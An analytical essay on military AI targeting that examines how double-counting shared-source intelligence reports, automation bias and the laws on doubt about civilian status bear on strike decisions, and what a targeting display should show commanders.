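| ffrench-Constant and colleagues | Calibration on multiple-choice questions | Sources that conflict or share an origin |
| *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* | Choice of targets and tolerance of casualties | Confidence about what a target is |
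| Shao and colleagues | Exact calibration under known dependence | Realistic documents with uncertain origins |

The US Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.101* (2024) is a manual for operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, meaning tests under realistic conditions of use. The department's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) covers testing during development. Slides from CSIAC (2025), a department information centre, explain that manuals set out what testers must do and guidebooks explain how to do it. The slides describe the guidance as still evolving. *Weapon Systems Testing* (December 2025), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, concluded that the department needed to update its testing policies.

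Guidance this broad is unlikely to settle the details that matter for fusion. An office testing Maven's new warnings about inconsistent intelligence, for example, would have to decide what counts as a conflict, how many cases to use at each level and how much a copied report may change the result. It could start by ageing a sample of sound records and counting how many the software flags.

Declassified files could supply the realistic documents that public tests lack. For example, the Curveball reports have a known origin and outcome, and they come with contradictory evidence that analysts dismissed at the time. But models were almost certainly trained on accounts of the outcome, so testers would need to change the names, places and technical details, and in some versions make the informant honest.

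## What should a decision-maker be told, and when is confidence high enough to act?

Confidence is high enough to act when the expected benefit of acting outweighs the expected harm of being wrong. If a commander judges a wrongful strike to be 20 times as bad as a rightful one is good, the probability that the target is military must exceed 0.952. Three independent reports on the building give a probability of 0.985, which is above that threshold, but three copies of one report give only 0.80. The commander therefore also needs to know where the reports came from.

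### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that the building is military, G the good done by striking a military building, and L the harm done by striking a civilian one. Not striking counts as zero. Striking is better on average when:

p × G > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (L + G)

With L = 20 and G = 1, the threshold for acting is a probability of 20/21, or 0.952, which is odds of 20:1. Three independent reports of military use meet it, with odds of 64:1. Two independent reports give 16:1, and any number of copies of a single report gives 4:1, so neither is enough to act on.

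Treating three copies of one report as independent therefore changes the decision only if L is between 4 and 64 times G. Below that range one report is enough to justify a strike, and above it even three independent reports are too few. If L is 20 times G, a planner who believes the 0.985 probability expects 100 such strikes to bring a net gain of about 68G. If the reports are copies, on average 80 of those strikes are rightful and 20 are wrongful, for a net loss of 320G.

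Even when confidence passes the threshold, checking first may be better than striking immediately. With three independent reports, the expected value of an immediate strike is (64 − 20)/65, or 0.68, times the value of a rightful one. If a fresh image would settle the question, checking is better unless the delay reduces the value of a rightful strike by more than 31%. Delay might reduce it that much for a missile launcher about to move, but rarely for a building.

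### Can the costs go on one scale?

Many people would deny that any number expresses how bad it is to kill civilians by mistake. A ratio of 20 implies that 21 rightful strikes more than make up for one wrongful one, as if enough rightful strikes could justify the deaths. The people who might die have no say in the ratio, and the side that sets it benefits. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) also objects to treating probabilistic outputs as substitutes for legal assessment.

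A commander who refuses to name a ratio still makes the trade-off. One who would strike at 0.95 but not at 0.90 is acting as if the ratio were between 9 and 19. There is good reason to state the ratio, since others can then challenge it, but this doesn't show that any particular ratio is justified.

In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss represent targeting decisions with formulas but warn against using them as "mechanical deterministic calculations". They reject a fixed threshold. The cost formula is compatible with much of their view because its threshold changes with the stakes. Schmitt writes in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that a more valuable target can justify more uncertainty.

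However, the formula allows too much on its own, and legal rules limit what it can justify. If the benefit of a rightful strike were four times the harm of a wrongful one, the threshold would fall to 0.20, and the formula would permit a commander to attack a building that was probably civilian.

### What the law says about doubt

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that more than 170 states have joined, requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. If there is doubt about whether a school, house or other normally civilian object is making an effective contribution to military action, attackers must presume that it is not (Article 52(3)). Under Article 50(1), a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian".

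The United States has not joined the treaty, and in its 2015 Law of War Manual the Pentagon denied that any such presumption existed in customary law, which binds states regardless of treaties. It reversed that position in 2023. According to *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), commanders must now presume civilian status unless the available information indicates otherwise. They need an "honest and genuine belief" that the target is military, but the manual sets no fixed standard of proof. They may attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith, take feasible steps to verify the target and meet their other duties to reduce harm to civilians.

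The other countries' positions below come from a second post in the same series, Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), by Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts.

| Country | Treatment of doubt |
|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The presumption applies only to "substantial doubt" |
| Norway | Commanders weigh the doubt against the importance of the attack and the consequences of not attacking |
| Australia | People get the benefit of the doubt |
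| Denmark | The same, but the manual lists cases where the presumption does not apply |
| United States, 2015 | No presumption |
| United States, 2023 | A presumption, but commanders may attack despite some doubt |

Nasu and Watts consider it unsettled whether customary law includes the presumption of civilian status. Schmitt thinks the rule on persons is customary, citing a 2004 judgment of the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Nasu and Watts also argue that the 2023 manual goes further than the treaty, because it makes civilian status the starting point even without a particular reason for doubt.

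A third post, Articles of War's *2023 DOD Manual Revision*, raises the practical objection that lawyers can't tell a commander how much certainty overcomes the presumption. None of these rules gives a number. But the presumption suggests that even odds are the wrong starting point for an ordinary building. If one in ten similar buildings is military, three independent reports raise the odds from 1:9 to 64:9, a probability of 0.88. That is below the 0.952 threshold, although the same reports exceeded it when the starting odds were even.

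The duty to verify is more concrete. The US manual's examples include reviewing the reliability of the supporting information, checking no-strike lists and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals. These steps also check for fabricated, missing and stale evidence. How much verification is feasible depends on the time available, and according to the manual, the rules do not stop commanders from acting "at the speed of relevance".

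The legal researcher Marta Bo argues in the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* (2026) that failing to ensure that a targeting system's data are up to date would itself violate the duty to take precautions. Such a failure is not automatically a war crime, though Bo thinks gross failures can be evidence of intent or recklessness.

### Likelihood, confidence and grades for sources

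US intelligence analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203. It assigns a range of probabilities to each term for likelihood.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
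| Almost certain | 95–99% |

Phrases like "almost certain" may be too coarse for deciding whether to act. If wrongly acting is 50 times as bad as wrongly failing to act, the probability threshold for acting is 0.98, and an "almost certain" judgment could fall above or below it.

ICD 203 separates an analyst's confidence from likelihood. Confidence depends on the quality and quantity of the evidence and the analyst's understanding of the topic, and it must not be stated in the same sentence as a likelihood. An analyst could write: "The building is likely to be in military use. We have low confidence in this judgment because all three reports come from one informant." A commander given only the figure 0.80 would not know that the reports share a source.

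But the directive doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence. A paper from the National Intelligence University (2024) reports that agencies use different criteria and that the separate scales have confused senior officials. Its example of a nonsensical pairing is an invasion judged "almost certain" with low confidence. The criticism of that example is fair, but the pairing can sometimes make sense. For example, a randomly chosen house is almost certainly civilian even if nobody has examined it. In either case, giving the reason for low confidence, such as "one informant", is clearer than giving a level.

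NATO's code also uses two scales, but for individual reports. A letter from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable) grades the source, and a number from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable) grades the information. F means the source's reliability can't be judged, and 6 means the accuracy of the information can't be judged. An unknown informant with a plausible story might therefore be F3. Software that treats F as one step worse than E would rate an unknown source below one with a record of being unreliable.

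If an analyst takes two copies of a report as confirmation, the information gets a grade of 1, the top of the scale, without any new evidence. People may also fail to grade the two scales separately. *Certitude judgments in an operational environment* (Baker, McKendry and Mace, 1968) found that US Army personnel mostly gave matching grades, such as B with 2.

### What readers think the words mean

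Sherman Kent, who helped found modern US intelligence analysis, described the problem in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). A 1951 estimate had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". When Kent asked the colleagues who had agreed on that wording what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A standard scale doesn't help much if readers have to look it up. *Verbal probabilities* (Wintle, Fraser and colleagues, 2019) tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. Readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time without guidance and 66% when the range appeared in brackets beside the word. A linked table or pop-up note did not help substantially. Putting the range in the sentence is therefore an easy improvement, though a third of interpretations still missed it. Numbers also make it possible to score forecasts later, as in the Canadian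 study that found analysts too cautious.

Language models add another step of interpretation between the analyst and the commander. In *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans* (2024), Belém and colleagues asked ten models what probability a speaker had in mind when using phrases such as "probably". Most models gave answers roughly like people's, but the models' answers shifted much more than people's did depending on whether the statement was true. When a model summarises an informant's "probably", its summary might therefore reflect the model's own estimate of whether the claim is true. A commander who gave weight to both the summary and the model's own assessment would then count that estimate twice.

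### People count copies too

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Enke and Zimmermann tested whether people account for a shared source when the rules are fully explained. Participants estimated an unknown number from computer-generated signals. In one condition, they saw the first signal, then three messages that each averaged it with a different new signal.

Suppose the first signal is 40 and the other three are all 100. The participant sees 40, 70, 70 and 70. Averaging these gives 62.5, but working out the original signals and averaging those gives 85. Many participants averaged the messages as if they were independent, although most had the mathematical skill to do better. Others corrected for the shared signal almost fully. Drawing people's attention to the original signals greatly reduced the error.

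In *The Illusion of Consensus* (2019), Yousif, Aboody and Keil found a similar problem with news articles. Participants were about as confident in a conclusion when several articles relied on one primary source as when each had its own. This happened even when participants had just said that independent sources were more believable.

Follow-up experiments suggest that people give repeated claims too much weight partly because they are unsure what counts as independent. When Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) made the independence of the sources explicit in *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, participants trusted a true consensus more than a repeated claim. They still gave the repeated claim more weight than a claim without a consensus. Labelling where each claim came from should therefore help, but it won't remove the error completely.

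### When the system's verdict becomes evidence

Suppose an analyst reads two independent reports of military use and reaches odds of 16:1, a probability of 0.94. The fusion system, given the same reports, also outputs 0.94. If the analyst treats this as new evidence and multiplies the odds, the result is 256:1, or 0.996. The correct odds are still 16:1, below the 20:1 threshold, so the double counting leads to a strike that the threshold should have ruled out.

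The analyst should add only the system's evidence that they don't already have. In base-2 log-odds, the analyst and the system each have 4, all of it from the same reports, so the total is 4 + 4 − 4 = 4. If the system had also read a third independent report of military use, the total would be 4 + 6 − 4 = 6, a probability of 0.985. A channel filter makes the same subtraction between two trackers, but the analyst can make it only if they know what the system read. A second reading of the same reports can still catch a misreading, but it adds no new observation of the building.

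Automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated aid too readily, is a separate problem that can lead an analyst to ignore contrary evidence or stop looking for it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave students a simulated flight task, some with a mostly reliable aid (*Does automation bias decision-making?*, 1999). When the aid failed to announce an event, students using it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. Both groups had the working instruments they needed to respond correctly.

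Professional experience only partly protects against wrong AI suggestions. In *Automation bias in mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to categorize mammograms, each shown with a category supposedly suggested by AI. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists did so 80% and 20% of the time.

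In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) used a more military task, asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. People with no experience of AI tended to be slightly sceptical of it, while those with a little knowledge were the most likely to over-rely on it, so brief training could make the bias worse. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and trained officers may behave differently.

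### Does approval show control?

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told a US congressional human rights commission that a person can be formally responsible for a strike without much control over it. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) quotes the AI-governance researcher Anna Mysyshyn as saying, "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control." Mysyshyn said that the person approving a recommendation often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge it. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA said that faster targeting can make it hard to establish afterwards whether anyone exercised real judgment. The military ethicist Joseph Chapa asked whether investigators can audit a system's decisions, since small changes in its inputs can produce very different outputs.

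This testimony did not measure how often approvals fail. A military could measure that by putting known mistakes into the files that approvers review. Suppose an approver accepts 98% of sound targets and 90% of mistaken ones. An approval then has a likelihood ratio of 98/90, or 1.09, which makes it almost no evidence that the target is sound. If the probability that the target is sound was 0.90 before the approval, it rises only to 0.91. If the approver accepted only half of the mistaken targets, it would rise to about 0.95.

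The case for AI review is that software can compare every record with recent images and public sources, which people don't have time to do. Bo points out that such systems can flag old data and prompt further checks. Suppose reviewers and software each independently catch 60% of outdated entries. Together they catch 84%. If the reviewers relax and catch only 20% of what the software misses, the total is 68%, still more than the 60% reviewers would catch alone. But for faults the software doesn't check for, the share caught falls from 60% to 20%.

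So the witnesses could be right and AI review could still be useful. It can catch more mistakes overall while making people less likely to notice the ones it doesn't check for, which is roughly what officials described after Minab. The benefit depends on reviewers knowing which checks the software made.

To make human review more substantial, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) recommends giving a human at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon engages, with waivers and an exception for urgent defence. Five seconds might be enough to stop an obvious error, but not to find out what a building is used for. There should be time for a longer review when targets are chosen in advance. Spending ten minutes on each of the roughly 1,000 targets struck on the first day of the Iran war would have taken about 167 hours, or roughly a week's work for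 four people. In ten minutes, a reviewer could look quickly at a recent image and search for the site's name, though hard cases would need longer.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in July, would require commanders to verify an AI-enabled system's targets with a secondary source or data. Axios expects any such limits to advance through the annual defence policy bill (*Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons*, 2026). The verification requirement addresses the problem more directly than a time limit does, but a secondary source may not be independent. A planner could check the system's output against the same outdated database that supplied it.

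President Trump's 2026 memorandum on military AI calls for "rigorous oversight" but, as Small Wars Journal (2026) reports, does not specify who would provide it or what it would involve.

### What to put on the screen

The display should show a commander whether the answer depends on an assumption that someone could check. For the building, it could show "0.985 if the three reports are independent, 0.80 if they share an origin". The threshold of 0.952 lies between the two, so the next step is to trace the reports. If their origins are unknown, the display should show that and not default to the higher figure.

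| What to show | Example | Error it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Sources grouped by origin | Three reports, one informant | Taking copies as confirmation |
| Disagreements | A separate source reports civilian use | Missing a conflict behind a single figure |
| Dates of observation | Latest image is seven years old | Treating an old record as current |
| Missing evidence | No recent image; no-strike list not checked | Taking an unmade check as a clean result |

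Decision-makers should be told the dates of the original observations, because a report written yesterday may describe an old image. They should also be told which checks found nothing and which were never made, since only a completed check can be evidence.

ODNI already requires analysts to describe source quality, the age of information, gaps and significant contrary evidence. It applies the same standards to visual material, including interactive displays. It is less clear whether a military targeting screen counts as an intelligence product, but the requirements would suit such a screen.

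Analysts could also record a provisional judgment before seeing the system's verdict, which would preserve any disagreement and might reduce automation bias. They would still need a list of the evidence that both they and the system used, to avoid counting it twice.

A commander facing hundreds of targets won't read four categories of detail for each one, and frequent warnings are easy to dismiss. The screen could prioritize cases where tracing a source, resolving a conflict or obtaining a new image could move the probability across the threshold for acting. It should also include a random sample of the other cases to catch any problems the software has missed.
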